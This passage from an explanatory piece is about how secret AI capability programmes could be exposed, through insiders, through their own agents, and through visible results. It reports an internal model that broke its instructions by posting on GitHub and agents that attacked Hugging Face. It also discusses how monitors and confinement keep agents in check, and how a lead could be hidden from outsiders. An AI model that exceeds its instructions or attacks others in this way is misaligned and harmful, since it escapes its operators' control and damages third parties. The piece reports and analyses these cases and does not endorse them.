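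The two routes often overlap. An employee can tell an intruder where to look, and an intruder can find out which employees are in debt or unhappy. Hackers may be unable to reach a computer with no outside connection unless someone in the building helps them.

### The programme's own AI agents

AI agents can also expose their operator. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an internal model had violated its instructions by posting publicly on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The agents that attacked Hugging Face the same month gave another company a reason to investigate where they came from. A post or an attack can show people that an unknown system exists, and sometimes how capable it is, even if they were not looking for it.

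Replacing staff with agents may therefore exchange one source of exposure for another. Anthropic's monitors analysed more than a billion agent decisions in August 2026. If one decision in a billion revealed something important to outsiders, a programme of that size would be exposed about once a month. Nobody has measured the real rate, and most mistakes would probably reveal nothing important.

Agents are easier to confine than people in some ways. A company can cut them off from the internet, whereas employees go home in the evening. Scher notes that monitoring AI systems closely raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people closely. But an agent may be less useful without internet access, so a company in a hurry has a reason to loosen the restrictions.

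### Using the lead

Using a hidden capability can give outsiders direct evidence of it. A company might solve famous mathematical problems, release a series of unusually good products or find software flaws that nobody else had noticed. A state might break into well-defended networks or design better weapons. An outsider who can examine the result learns what the holder can do, which a photograph of a data centre would not show.

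But the result exposes the lead only if outsiders attribute it to a hidden AI system. The Allies protected Ultra by sending an aircraft to be seen before they attacked a ship. An AI company could similarly credit a discovery to its human researchers, or release only a weaker model. Scher suggests testing released models for improvements that known computing power and algorithms cannot explain. He acknowledges that this cannot work if developers keep the model entirely secret, and that nobody can yet predict very well how good a model should be.

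The risk of exposure varies with how a company uses its model. Enemies can study a weapon once it is used, and customers can study a product once it is sold. Using the model to develop the next one leaves almost no evidence outside the company, so the company could benefit from its lead for some time while only its own staff saw the results.
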